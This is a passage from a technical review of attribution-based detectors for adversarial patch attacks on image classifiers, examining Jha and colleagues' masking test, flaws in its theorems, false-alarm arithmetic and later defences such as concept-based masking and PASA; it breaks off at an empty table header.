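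If both pixels belong to the patch, the patch's total attribution is 1 in every row, and the baseline only affects which of its pixels receive the attribution. A detector that looks for a region of high attribution could tolerate this better than one that ranks individual pixels. The baseline causes more trouble when the output depends on the contrast between the patch and its surroundings. For example, if a black patch on a white wall produces the output, a black baseline attributes all of it to the wall.

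A black baseline also favours bright pixels. With the same average gradient, a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets nine times the score of one at 0.1, so a bright sky can get a lot of attribution even if its effect per unit of brightness is modest. LaVAN noise with unrestricted values can be further from the baseline than any ordinary pixel, which should make it easier for Integrated Gradients to find. This doesn't help with patches in ordinary image files, which can't store such values.

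### A disputed theorem

Jha, Raj and colleagues give a mathematical argument that seems to contradict the distinction between sensitivity and contribution. Their Theorem 1 states that the attribution Aⱼ of feature j, divided by the feature's value xⱼ, is approximately the sensitivity of the output to that feature near the input.

With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients attribution Aⱼ is the feature's value xⱼ times the average gradient along the path, so Aⱼ/xⱼ is the average gradient. The proof requires this average to be close to the gradient at the end of the path. The derivative of Aⱼ with respect to xⱼ is the sum of the average gradient and a term containing the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes. The proof drops this second term.

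Dropping this term is harmless if the network is nearly linear along the path, but when a feature saturates, the gradient changes a lot. In the earlier example of a function that is flat beyond x = 1, x gets an attribution of 1 at x = 2, so the ratio is ½, while the true sensitivity is 0. The dropped term is −½, so keeping it would have given the right answer.

The referee who questioned the black baseline also called the theorem suspicious, because a main reason to use Integrated Gradients is that it can give high attribution to features whose gradient is zero. After the authors replied, the referee accepted the rest of the derivation but still doubted that they could drop the second-derivative term. The paper notes that the ratio does not vanish when the ordinary gradient does, and presents this as an advantage. It probably is one, but it makes the ratio a poor estimate of local sensitivity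 in the cases where people have most reason to prefer Integrated Gradients.

The objection only slightly weakens the method. Jha, Raj and colleagues use the ratio to decide which features to replace with baseline values, choosing those with high ratios more often. As the referee says, people will accept without a theorem that changing unimportant features is unlikely to change the output, provided the attribution method is good. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is good for patches.

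### Does the heat map depend on the network at all?

A map can look convincing because it traces the outlines of the photograph, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this. One of their checks replaces the trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining it. According to *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), only variants of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Methods that multiply by the input, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline, probably copy some of the picture into the map.

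An attribution method can pass these checks and still miss a patch. The plain gradient passed, yet a similar gradient map mostly highlighted areas outside the LaVAN noise. Grad-CAM also passed, but it completely missed Subramanya and colleagues' universal "bus" patch. The checks can rule out maps that don't depend on the network, but a map that does depend on it can still miss the cause of a particular label.

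Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether saliency maps change when an attack changes the label. They attacked the network VGG16 with faint noise over the whole image and compared the maps for the clean and attacked versions. With every existing method they tried, the two maps looked the same, even though the labels differed. Their explanation is that different labels can get their scores from the same pixels. If a dog's head adds 5 to the scores for both "sheepdog" and "wolf", it will be bright on both maps, although it doesn't help decide between the labels.

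Gu and Tresp therefore scale each label's map so that its values add up to the same total, then subtract one map from another. They apply this to Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Other researchers had dismissed that method as a partial reconstruction of the image. Gu and Tresp found that its maps for two labels have zeros in nearly the same places, but that the sizes of the other values differ. The usual rescaling for display hides this difference. When they altered the pixels that the subtracted map marked as relevant, the network recovered more of its accuracy on attacked images than when they used the other maps.

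Their attacks were not patches, which change the image much more visibly. But subtraction could help with untargeted patches that lead to a similar label, because the evidence on the object supports both labels and would largely cancel out. Subtraction requires the original label, which a defender doesn't know. The runner-up label might often be a good guess, though not if the attack has pushed the original label far down the ranking.

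### Scoring attribution methods

The most common test of a heat map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. Ancona and colleagues ran this test on an image of a handwritten zero, deleting one pixel at a time. Pixels chosen by occlusion lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels those chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time, finds the features that matter most on their own, while Integrated Gradients is better at finding groups that matter together. Ancona and colleagues also prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, no method they study can give scores that add up to the effect of removing a group of features for every possible group, so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

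Deletion can also mislead because a photograph full of blank pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training. The score may fall because the image is strange, not because the deleted pixels were important. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) tries to avoid this by using adversarial perturbations to check the regions that 16 attribution methods mark as important. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing perturbation tests often have difficulty distinguishing valid methods from randomly generated maps. If so, a good deletion score is weak evidence for a method without a random map's score for comparison.

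In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested 17 attribution maps on detectors of AI-generated and AI-edited product photographs. They deleted the regions each map marked as important and compared the fall in the detector's score with the fall for a random map. On edited photographs, 12 of the 17 maps beat the random one. Methods that alter the input and measure the change in output did best, while no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. But with an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one, so the ranking of the methods depended partly on the detector. The poor result for Grad-CAM may not apply to adversarial patches, because the evidence that an image is synthetic can be spread over the whole frame.

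Another approach is to score an attribution map by whether it marks the right place. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) checks whether a map's highest point falls inside the box around the main object. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92. But the box usually covers a large area in the middle of the picture, so any compact map with its peak near the centre scores well. High scores on this test are therefore not evidence that a method can find a small patch in a corner.

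Patches avoid this problem because the experimenter can put the cause anywhere. The experimenter also knows the cause, whereas with an ordinary picture of a cow the network might be using the grass. Two related benchmarks introduce the cause during training instead. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) adds artefacts to bird photographs so that a network can learn to use them as a shortcut, and measures the share of attribution that falls on the region containing them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors, where a network is trained to respond to a trigger chosen in advance.

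These benchmarks should not require all of the attribution to fall on the planted region, since the background can also contribute. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies networks that outline objects, measures both the effect of deleting the pixels with the highest attribution and how much attribution falls outside the target region. For patches, using both measures would help distinguish the background's real influence from noise in the map.

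### Which method should a detector use?

A detector must identify the features that produced the label, so the plain gradient is a poor choice even though it takes the least compute. Integrated Gradients is better, preferably with more than one baseline so that it doesn't miss dark patches. Jha, Jha and colleagues chose it because it satisfies a set of axioms, but they did not compare it with other methods on patches. The case for it over occlusion is therefore weaker than its popularity in this research might suggest.

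Occlusion is more direct, but its results depend heavily on the size of the square when the network is saturated. In the example F = min(10, 2p + b) with p = 8 and b = 1, the score stays at 10 until p falls below 4.5. Hiding a quarter of the patch reduces p only to 6, so the score doesn't change and the patch gets an attribution of zero, while hiding the whole patch lowers the score by 9. The defender therefore needs squares about as large as the patch, but doesn't know how large the patch is.

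Large squares at least keep the computation for occlusion manageable. Moving a 42-pixel square across a 299-pixel image 21 pixels at a time takes 13 positions in each direction, or 169 evaluations of the network. Integrated Gradients usually needs 20 to 300. Finer settings for occlusion require more evaluations. In tests by Kuturin and colleagues, occlusion took 44.9 seconds per map, compared with 12.4 seconds for their chosen combination of regional maps.

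Because the ranking of attribution methods can change with the network, a defender should test them on the network that will be used, by pasting known patches into ordinary photographs and measuring how much attribution lands on the patch. The patches should appear in many positions, and the methods should be compared with a random map and a simple blob in the centre. The defender should also check the worst cases as well as the average, because a method with a good average may still miss some patches entirely.

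## How few pixels must be masked before the label changes?

Someone looking at a heat map still has to judge whether a bright corner is suspicious. Jha, Jha and colleagues replaced that judgement with a masking test, which blacks out the pixels with the highest attribution, a few at a time, until the label changes. On Inception v3, blacking out 0.4% of the pixels changed the label of about 99% of the images on which a patch attack had succeeded. It also changed the label of 33% of clean images, so the test doesn't completely separate the two groups.

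### The procedure

The test takes a network, an image and a step size. It computes Integrated Gradients scores against a baseline such as an all-black image, discards every pixel with a zero or negative score, and sorts the rest from highest to lowest. It then blacks out the top fraction δ of the list and runs the network again. If the label stays the same, it enlarges δ by one step and repeats. Once the label changes, it returns the current δ, which Jha and colleagues call the robustness of the network on that input:

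ρ(M, x) = the smallest tested δ for which M(G(x, δ)) ≠ M(x)

Here M(x) is the label of image x, and G(x, δ) is the image with the top fraction δ of its positively scored pixels blacked out. Suppose 40,000 pixels have positive scores and the step is 0.1%. The first round blacks out the top 40 pixels, the second the top 80 and the third the top 120. If the label changes in the third round, the robustness is 0.3%.

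The algorithm computes the Integrated Gradients scores only once, so each round requires just one more evaluation of the network. But the ranking can go out of date, because once the top pixels are black, the label may depend on pixels that scored low in the original image.

A defender can choose a threshold and flag every image whose robustness is at or below it. Jha and colleagues compare the network to fast, intuitive thinking and the masking test to slow, deliberate thinking, a distinction they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argue that an attacker would then have to fool the network and the masking test at once.

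They also define a summary for a whole set of images X:

S(M, X, δ) = 1 − (share of images in X with ρ ≤ δ)

As written, this is the share of images that keep their label. But the same paper claims that an attack needs a small S to escape detection, which makes sense only if S counts changed labels. Raj, Jha and Jha's shorter workshop version of the study, *Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, also labels S as "changed labels" in its plots. The "1 −" is probably a mistake, but it doesn't affect the results, because the text always specifies whether a percentage refers to changed or unchanged labels.

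### Results on patched photographs

Jha and colleagues pasted three patches onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Two were of Brown and colleagues' type, with the targets "banana" and "toaster", and covered 25% of the image. The third was a LaVAN patch of 50 × 50 pixels with the target "baseball". The network gave the target label to 347 images with the banana patch, 376 with the toaster patch and 747 with the baseball patch. The table gives the results for these successful attacks, for clean images and for attacks that add faint noise to the whole image.

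| ImageNet photographs | Label changed with 0.4% masked |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| PGD noise | 71% |
| FGSM noise, three strengths | 71% to 76% |
| DeepFool noise | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 97% |
| Toaster patch | 98.14% |
| LaVAN baseball patch | 99.20% |
| Banana patch | 99.71% |

Masking changed the label on 369 of 376 toaster images, 741 of 747 baseball images and 346 of 347 banana images. The label stayed the same in only 14 of the 1,470 successful attacks.

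Clean images kept their label much more often, 82% of the time with 0.1% of pixels masked and 67% with 0.4% masked. These rates are still poor for a detector that would mostly be used on clean photographs.

In one photograph of a yawl (a small sailing boat), the top 2% of positively scored pixels include the people on board. After Jha and colleagues add a patch, the people drop out of the top 2%, and most of the masked pixels are in the patch. The clean photograph keeps the label "yawl" even with 4% masked.

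The patches were oddly weak. Jha and colleagues write that 25% was the smallest size that could fool the network consistently, yet the banana and toaster patches succeeded on only 35% and 38% of the images. Brown and colleagues' own patch did much better at a smaller size, according to the LaVAN paper's figures. A patch that only narrowly beats the original label is easy to defeat by masking. If many of the 723 successful banana and toaster attacks succeeded narrowly, the masking test would look better than it would against a stronger patch. Jha and colleagues don't report the network's confidence in the target labels, which would help show whether the attacks succeeded narrowly.

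In the experiment that compared four patch sizes, from 25% to 40% of the image, a caption says that masking 0.4% of the pixels changed "nearly 80%" of the labels. That is well below the 98% and 99.7% reported for patches of 25%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The caption may average over all four sizes. If so, and if the 25% patches were at 99%, the three larger sizes would have to average about 74%, which would make the effect of size quite large. The rates near 99% come from three particular patches and may not hold for larger ones.

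### Faint noise is fragile too

Jha and colleagues' central hypothesis is that adversarial images depend on a few features with high attribution, and that patches show this most clearly because they are confined to one place. Patches do have the highest rates in the table, but the rates for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner noise are only a few points lower, even though both kinds of noise can spread over the whole picture.

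A likely reason is that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The resulting image is just past the boundary between two labels, so almost any disturbance can push it back. FGSM takes a single step of fixed size and PGD takes several, and neither is designed to stop as soon as the label changes. Their images were more resistant to masking. So a label can be fragile because its evidence is concentrated in a few pixels or because it scored barely higher than another label, and the masking test doesn't distinguish between the two.

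The results on MNIST's handwritten digits complicate this explanation. With the top 20% of pixels masked, the label changed on 72% of FGSM images, 68% of PGD images, 67% of DeepFool images and only 53% of Carlini-Wagner images. Carlini-Wagner noise, the most fragile on ImageNet, was the most resistant on MNIST. Of the clean digits, 94% kept their label with 10% masked and 81% with 20% masked.

### What does 0.4% mean in pixels?

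The input to Inception v3 has 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, so 0.4% is about 358 pixels and 0.1% is about 89. The LaVAN patch in the experiment has 2,500 pixels. Even if all 358 masked pixels fell inside the patch, they would cover only about 14% of it.

This assumes that a feature is a whole pixel. If each of a pixel's three colour values counts as a separate feature, the image has 268,203 features and 0.4% of them is about 1,073. The patch then has 7,500 features, and the mask still covers at most 14% of them. But it could change one colour value in as many as 1,073 of the patch's 2,500 pixels.

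The true number may be lower, because the paper defines the percentage in two ways. The formal definition uses a fraction of all features, while the algorithm uses a fraction of only those with positive scores. If half the pixels have positive scores, 0.4% is 179 pixels under the algorithm's definition.

The MNIST results suggest that the experiments followed the algorithm. A digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the strokes typically cover about a fifth of them. With a black baseline, the black background scores zero, so all the positive scores are on the strokes. Masking 20% of all 784 pixels would remove 157, about enough to erase the digit, and would probably not have left 81% of the labels unchanged. Masking 20% of the positively scored pixels would remove at most about a fifth of the strokes, which fits the result much better. So 358 is best read as an upper limit.

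### Why does a damaged patch stop working?

Ordinary objects usually provide more evidence than a network needs to classify them. Suppose a dog's ears, snout, coat, legs and tail each add 4 points to the score for "dog", and the strongest rival label has 9 points. The score for "dog" is then 20, and masking any two of these parts would lower it to 12, which is still enough to keep the label.

An attacker has no particular reason to build such a reserve into a patch. The optimisation rewards a pattern for raising the target label's score when all of it is present. Brown and colleagues trained their patch to tolerate changes of position, angle and size, but not missing pixels. LaVAN's procedure also stops once the target label is steadily at 90% confidence. At that point, the target's raw score may be only 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1) above the runner-up's, although the lead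 is larger if several labels share the remaining 10%.

The damage from masking also spreads inside the network. The first layer of Inception v3 processes the image in windows of 3 × 3 pixels. If a mask blacks out 14% of a patch's pixels at random, the chance that a given window contains no black pixel is 0.86⁹, or about 25%, so the mask affects about three quarters of the windows. High-scoring pixels tend to cluster, so in practice fewer windows would be affected.

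Size explains part of the contrast with clean images. The same 358 pixels make up only about 1.2% of an object that fills a third of the picture, and scattering them over it would leave about 90% of the windows intact. Masking would therefore affect a large object less than a small patch, even if the object's evidence were just as finely tuned. But size can't explain the banana and toaster results. A patch covering 25% of the image has about 22,350 pixels, of which 358 is 1.6%, yet nearly all of these attacks failed after masking. Either a small part of each patch produced most of its effect, or the patches' target labels had scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

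LaVAN noise made for a single image fails when shifted by one pixel, which is strong evidence that patches are finely tuned. The noise also failed when Karmon and colleagues moved it to another photograph, unless they moved a border from the original photograph with it, about 25% wide on each side.

However, Jha and colleagues pasted the same LaVAN patch onto many photographs, so they must have used the transferable kind, which tolerates shifts well. In tests with unrestricted pixel values, Karmon and colleagues placed 14 such patches at every second pixel position on 100 images. On average, the target label reached at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions, and the network lost the original label at 97% of them. So a patch can tolerate movement and still fail when a few hundred of its pixels turn black. The one-pixel result shows how fragile an adversarial pattern can be, but it doesn't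 explain the 99.20%.

A useful control would be to black out 358 randomly chosen pixels inside the patch and compare the result with blacking out the 358 that have the highest attribution. If the random mask worked just as well, the patch would be fragile everywhere, and attribution would only serve to locate it. If the random mask worked much less well, Integrated Gradients would be identifying the pixels that matter most within the patch. Jha and colleagues don't report this comparison, or one with random masks on clean images.

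### Does the largest mask settle the matter?

Jha and colleagues call an input robust at δ if no subset of the top fraction δ of its pixels changes the label when masked. Testing every subset is impossible, since the top 0.4% of an image's pixels is 358 pixels, which have 2³⁵⁸ subsets. They therefore state a theorem that if masking some subset of the positively scored pixels in the top fraction changes the label, then masking all of those pixels changes it too. A single test with the largest mask would then be enough.

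The proof relies on monotonicity, the assumption that removing more features with positive attribution can only weaken the label further. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this. Take two features a and b, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked, and let the lead of the current label over its rival be

g = 1 − 2a − 2b + 6ab

The network keeps the label as long as g is positive. With both features present, g = 3. On the Integrated Gradients path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to a is −2 + 6α, which averages 1, and the same holds for b. Each feature therefore has a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, the difference between g at the input and g at the baseline.

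| Masked | Lead g | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Kept |
| Only a | −1 | Changed |
| Only b | −1 | Changed |
| Both | 1 | Kept |

Masking either feature alone changes the label, but masking both restores it, so the theorem is false without the extra assumption. Each feature lowers the label's score on its own and raises it only when the other is present. Integrated Gradients averages these effects into one positive number.

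The theorem can fail even for a linear network, where features don't interact. Attribution methods usually explain the score of one label, but the decision depends on a comparison between labels. Suppose "toaster" has 10 points and "banana" has 9. The first feature contributes 2 points to "toaster" and none to "banana", and the second contributes 1 point to "toaster" and 4 to "banana". Both have positive attribution for "toaster". Masking the first leaves "toaster" with 8 points and "banana" with 9, so the label changes to "banana". Masking both leaves "toaster" with 7 and "banana" with 5, so the label changes back. Computing the attribution for the lead of one label over the other would avoid this problem, because the second feature would then score −3 and no longer be listed among the features with positive attribution.

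The stepwise algorithm depends much less on the theorem than a single test would. It stops at the first change, so in the linear example it would mask the first feature, find the label "banana" and return. It could still miss a change if its steps are so large that it masks both features in the same round. It also tests only masks that start at the top of the ranking, such as the first 100 pixels or the first 200, and never the second pixel without the first. The value it returns can therefore overstate an input's robustness as the paper defines it. This matters little for a detector, because its users need to know how often the stepwise test flags attacked and clean images, and they can measure that without the theorem.

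### A changed label is not a recovered label

Jha and colleagues' percentages all count images whose label changed, even if the new label was also wrong. A changed label is enough to detect an attack, but it doesn't show that the network has recovered the correct label. In an example from *Jujutsu*, a patch makes the network label a picture of a drumstick "toaster". Masking the suspicious region changes the label to "monitor", which is still wrong because the mask hides part of the picture that the network needed to identify the drumstick. When a generative network fills the hole with plausible content, the picture is labeled "drumstick" again.

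In their later paper on a confidence measure, Jha, Raj and colleagues show the yawl photograph with a banana patch and report that many of its masked versions return to the label "yawl". They don't give a recovery rate for the whole set of images, so it is unclear how many of the 1,456 changed labels were correct.

A defence may not have to remove the whole patch. *Jujutsu* reports that repairing only part of the patch region often removes the target label, which agrees with the finding that a mask over at most 14% of a LaVAN patch is usually enough. *PatchGuard++* makes the more cautious assumption that the label will change when a mask hides all the features the patch has corrupted, so it moves a mask large enough to cover them over every position in turn.

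### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent group seems to have repeated the 2019 experiment on a newer network. The workshop paper by Raj and colleagues reports the same figures as the longer version. The confidence paper by Jha, Raj and colleagues uses the same kinds of patches but masks pixels chosen at random, with weights based on attribution. The confidence score is the share of an image's masked versions that keep its original label. It was low for most patched images, but the paper shows this only as curves, without a detection rate at a fixed threshold.

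The closest later test is in *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), which used ResNet-50 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It replaced Integrated Gradients with CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's internal activations into recurring patterns called concepts and ranks them by their influence on the label. For every image, attacked or not, the defence maps where the two most influential concepts for the predicted label are active, then blurs the most active pixels on both maps. The table shows how often the defence restored the correct label after successful attacks with patches of three sizes, and how often clean images were labelled correctly.

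| Pixels blurred per map | Clean images | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 61.8% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| 3% | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 97.9% |

These are recovered labels, so the share of changed labels must be at least as high. The smallest masks still recovered only a little over half of the labels, and Mehrotra and colleagues had to blur about 5% per map to recover close to 95%.

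The percentages in the first column are probably too low. The results for 1% and 2% are almost identical, as are those for 3% and 4%, 5% and 6%, and so on up to 10%. This would happen if each map were a 7 × 7 grid, the usual size of ResNet-50's last activation maps. One cell is about 2% of the image, so the top 1% and the top 2% are both the same single cell, and the top 5% and the top 6% are both three cells. With two maps, the smallest setting would then blur between 2% and 4% of the image, at least five times as much as Jha and colleagues' 0.4%. Such a coarse grid would also explain why the smallest setting did worst on the largest patches. On an image 224 pixels wide, a cell is 32 pixels wide and a 3% patch is about 39, so one cell can't cover the patch.

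Clean images lost about 2 points of accuracy here with 5% blurred per map, whereas in the 2019 study by Jha and colleagues, a third of clean images changed label with only 0.4% masked. This may be partly because Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many dog breeds that differ in small details. Blurring is also gentler than blacking out, and a few compact regions may disturb a network less than hundreds of scattered black dots. The studies also used different networks and attribution methods, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The comparison does show that a mask's effect on clean images depends heavily on the set-up, so a threshold chosen for one system may be useless for another.

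*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses a similar loop with a different stopping rule to protect robot policies. The defence compares the arm position given by the robot's joint sensors with the position indicated by the policy's visual features, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is large. It then ranks small sections of the image by their contribution to the mismatch, excluding those where the arm should be. It masks the highest-ranked sections step by step until the mismatch falls below the alarm threshold or the mask reaches a preset limit.

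In a test with a real arm, the robot completed 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch and no defence, and 16 of 20 with a patch and the defence. This supports removing a patch's influence in small steps on a current model. However, it does not replicate the label test, because the attribution explains the mismatch instead of the robot's action, and the loop can stop even if the action has not changed.

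## How often would such an alarm be wrong?

On the photographs that Jha, Jha and colleagues used, the masking test with a threshold of 0.4% catches about 99% of successful patch attacks. It also flags 33% of clean images, so most of its alarms are false unless attacks are very common.

Suppose 1 image in 10 contains a patch, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.99/0.33 = 3. The odds become 3 to 9, so 25% of the alarms are real. The table gives the expected results for a million images.

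| Images with a successful patch | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 297,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 326,700 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 329,670 | 0.3% |

In the last row, someone who checked every alarm would look at 333 clean images for each attacked one. On a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the detector would raise about ten false alarms a second. The false alarms would probably come in long runs, because neighbouring frames look alike.

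The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 1% of successful attacks pass the test, compared with 67% of clean images, so passing it divides the odds of an attack by 67. If 1 image in 10 has a patch, about 1 in 600 of the images that pass has one. The test could work as a first filter that clears most clean images and leaves the rest to a slower check, such as moving the suspicious region to other images.

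Lowering the threshold doesn't help enough. With 0.1% of pixels masked, the false alarm rate is still 18%, so even with a detector that caught every patch, an alarm would multiply the odds that an image has a patch by only 5.6. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real when 1 image in 1,000 has a patch.

The detection rate also leaves out failed attacks. Of the 1,000 photographs with the LaVAN patch, 747 got the target label "baseball", and the test flagged 741 of these. If the test flagged a third of the other 253, as it does with clean images, it would catch about 82% of all the patched photographs. For the banana patch, which succeeded on 347 photographs, the same calculation gives 56%. Missing failed attacks matters little to a defender who only wants to avoid wrong labels, but more to one who wants to know whether anybody is attempting attacks.

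Concept-based masking, a more recent defence, has much better rates, though on easier images. In Mehrotra and colleagues' 2025 test, blurring the top 5% on each map restored the correct label in at least 94.4% of successful attacks, and the network labelled 97.9% of clean images correctly after the blurring. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the blurring changed the label would have a false alarm rate of about 2% and a likelihood ratio of about 45. Of its alarms, 83% would be real if 1 image in 10 had a patch, but only about 4% if 1 in 1,000 did. The false alarm rate would probably be higher with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with the ten in this test.

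### Which clean images set off the alarm?

Jha, Jha and colleagues don't say which clean images changed label. Photographs of small objects are likely candidates, because the same number of black pixels covers a larger share of a small object. Photographs with several objects are also likely candidates, because the top labels may have similar scores. If "desk" scores 10 and "monitor" scores 9, masking a small part of the desk could change the label.

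There is some indirect evidence that labels given with low confidence are easier to disturb. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Raj, 2020) describes SATYA, a defence against faint noise. It finds an image on the border between two labels and classifies random variations of it until one label has a statistically clear majority, then returns that label. For attacked photographs, SATYA needed more than five times as many samples when the network had classified the original with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 as when that confidence was above 0.8. The evidence is indirect because SATYA changes images at random and doesn't use masks chosen by attribution.

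Raj reports that SATYA identifies fewer than 2% of clean images as adversarial. This figure seems to come from the drop in accuracy on clean images, which was 1.77 points for the network CaffeNet (from 73.76% to 71.99%). A drop in accuracy can understate the false alarm rate, because images that gain the correct label offset images that lose it. With CaffeNet, 1,808 of 50,000 clean images lost the correct label and 919 gained it, so SATYA changed the label of at least 2,727, or 5.5%. For GoogLeNet, the same calculation gives at least 1.6%.

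### A score in place of a yes or no

A test that only reports whether the label changed gives a defender few thresholds to choose from. The attribution-based confidence metric, which Jha, Raj and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, gives each image a score between 0 and 1 instead. It first records the image's label and computes the attribution Aⱼ of every feature for that label. It then divides each attribution by the feature's value xⱼ, drops the sign, and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

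Pⱼ = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|

Next, it makes S copies of the image and randomly resets features in each copy to their baseline values with these probabilities. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label.

If three features have attributions of 6, −3 and 1 and values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the ratios of attribution to value, ignoring signs, are 6, 6 and 4. The reset probabilities are therefore 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. The second feature has half the attribution of the first but the same chance of a reset, because its value is also half as large. Its negative attribution makes no difference here, whereas the masking test would leave the feature out. If 150 of 200 copies keep the label, the score is 0.75.

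Jha, Raj and colleagues don't say how many features their experiments reset in each copy. Following their published algorithm literally would reset about one, because the probabilities add up to 1. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 colour values, and setting one of them to zero would almost never change the label, so nearly every image would score close to 1. The experiments must therefore have reset many more features per copy. The score generally falls as this number rises, so other researchers can't reuse a threshold without knowing it.

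They also don't give the number of copies, which determines how precise the score is. For a true score of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.04 with 100 copies and 0.014 with 1,000. With few copies, the same image will therefore sometimes score above the threshold on one run and below it on the next.

Jha, Raj and colleagues show the scores for the patches from the masking study only as curves. Most of the patched images score low, but the paper gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

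It does give figures for a classifier of handwritten digits. Scores were above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 26% of pictures of letters and 19% of pictures of clothes. A detector that flagged all other images as unfamiliar would flag 74% of the letters and 81% of the clothes, but also 30% of the digits. Its likelihood ratios would be about 2.5 for letters and 2.7 for clothes, slightly worse than the masking test's 3 for patches.

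One referee of the confidence paper by Jha, Raj and colleagues complained that plots of distributions make it hard to tell which of two methods is better. The referee asked for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. As an alternative, the referee suggested measuring how much accuracy improves when the classifier refuses to label the images with the lowest scores.

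The same referee wanted a comparison with calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, uses held-out images to fit a curve that converts the network's raw scores to probabilities. Jha, Raj and colleagues argued that their metric needs no such images, and added a comparison with Platt scaling after the first round of reviews. The referee replied that people usually have held-out images, and still found it unclear whether the new metric was better.

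The comparison covers rotated digits, so its result may not apply to patches. A patch can make the network predict the target label with high confidence, and a correction that depends only on the network's scores can't distinguish the patched image from a clean one with the same scores. Removing pixels gives the detector information that those scores don't contain.

### ML-LOO and the spread of attribution

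A detector can also look for unusual attribution scores. *ML-LOO* (2019) uses leave-one-out attribution, a form of occlusion that blanks one feature at a time, and then measures how widely the scores spread. One measure is the interquartile range, the width of the range containing the middle half of the scores. The full method also computes attributions for hidden layers and trains a detector on clean and attacked examples, so the defender needs samples of the attacks.

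*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version that doesn't train on attacked images. It computes the interquartile range of an image's Integrated Gradients scores and flags the image if that range exceeds a threshold set on clean images. Against several kinds of faint noise, its average AUC was 0.90 on handwritten digits but only 0.45 and 0.47 on two ImageNet networks. The full method may do better because it learns from examples and uses more layers.

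On ImageNet, the AUC against Carlini-Wagner noise was 0.11 on one network and 0.15 on the other, because the attacked images usually had a smaller spread than the clean ones. A detector that looked for small spreads would have reached 0.89 and 0.85. But against FGSM noise, the attacked images more often had the larger spread. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can flag spreads that are too small as well as too large, but will then get false alarms from clean images at both extremes.

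The interquartile range also seems poorly suited to small patches. A LaVAN patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers only about 3% of an image for Inception v3, so even if all its pixels had enormous scores, they would hardly move the boundary of the top quarter. The range could change much only if the patch also affected scores elsewhere. The share of attribution held by the top 1% of pixels would be a more natural measure. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test patches, so they give no evidence on this.

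### PASA: adding noise

Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA, adds random noise to the whole image and measures how much this changes the network's raw scores for all labels and the Integrated Gradients map. It adds up the absolute differences separately for the scores and the map, then compares each total with a threshold from clean images.

Whether high or low sensitivity to noise suggests an attack depends on the type of image. On handwritten digits, noise affects attacked images more than clean ones, but on colour photographs it affects clean images more. According to Bhusal and colleagues, this is because ordinary photographs tend to lie close to a boundary between labels, while attacks push them far from anything in the training data, where a little more noise makes little difference. On photographs, PASA therefore flags images that are too stable, whereas the masking test flags images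 that are too fragile.

These two approaches don't necessarily contradict each other, because adding noise everywhere is different from removing the pixels that matter most. The attacks also differ in how far they push an input past the decision boundary, as the masking results for faint noise suggested.

Bhusal and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked ones, and repeated the test ten times. The table gives PASA's results for the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. BIM is a version of FGSM that takes several small steps. "Weak" means changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, and "strong" means changes of at most 64.

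| Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
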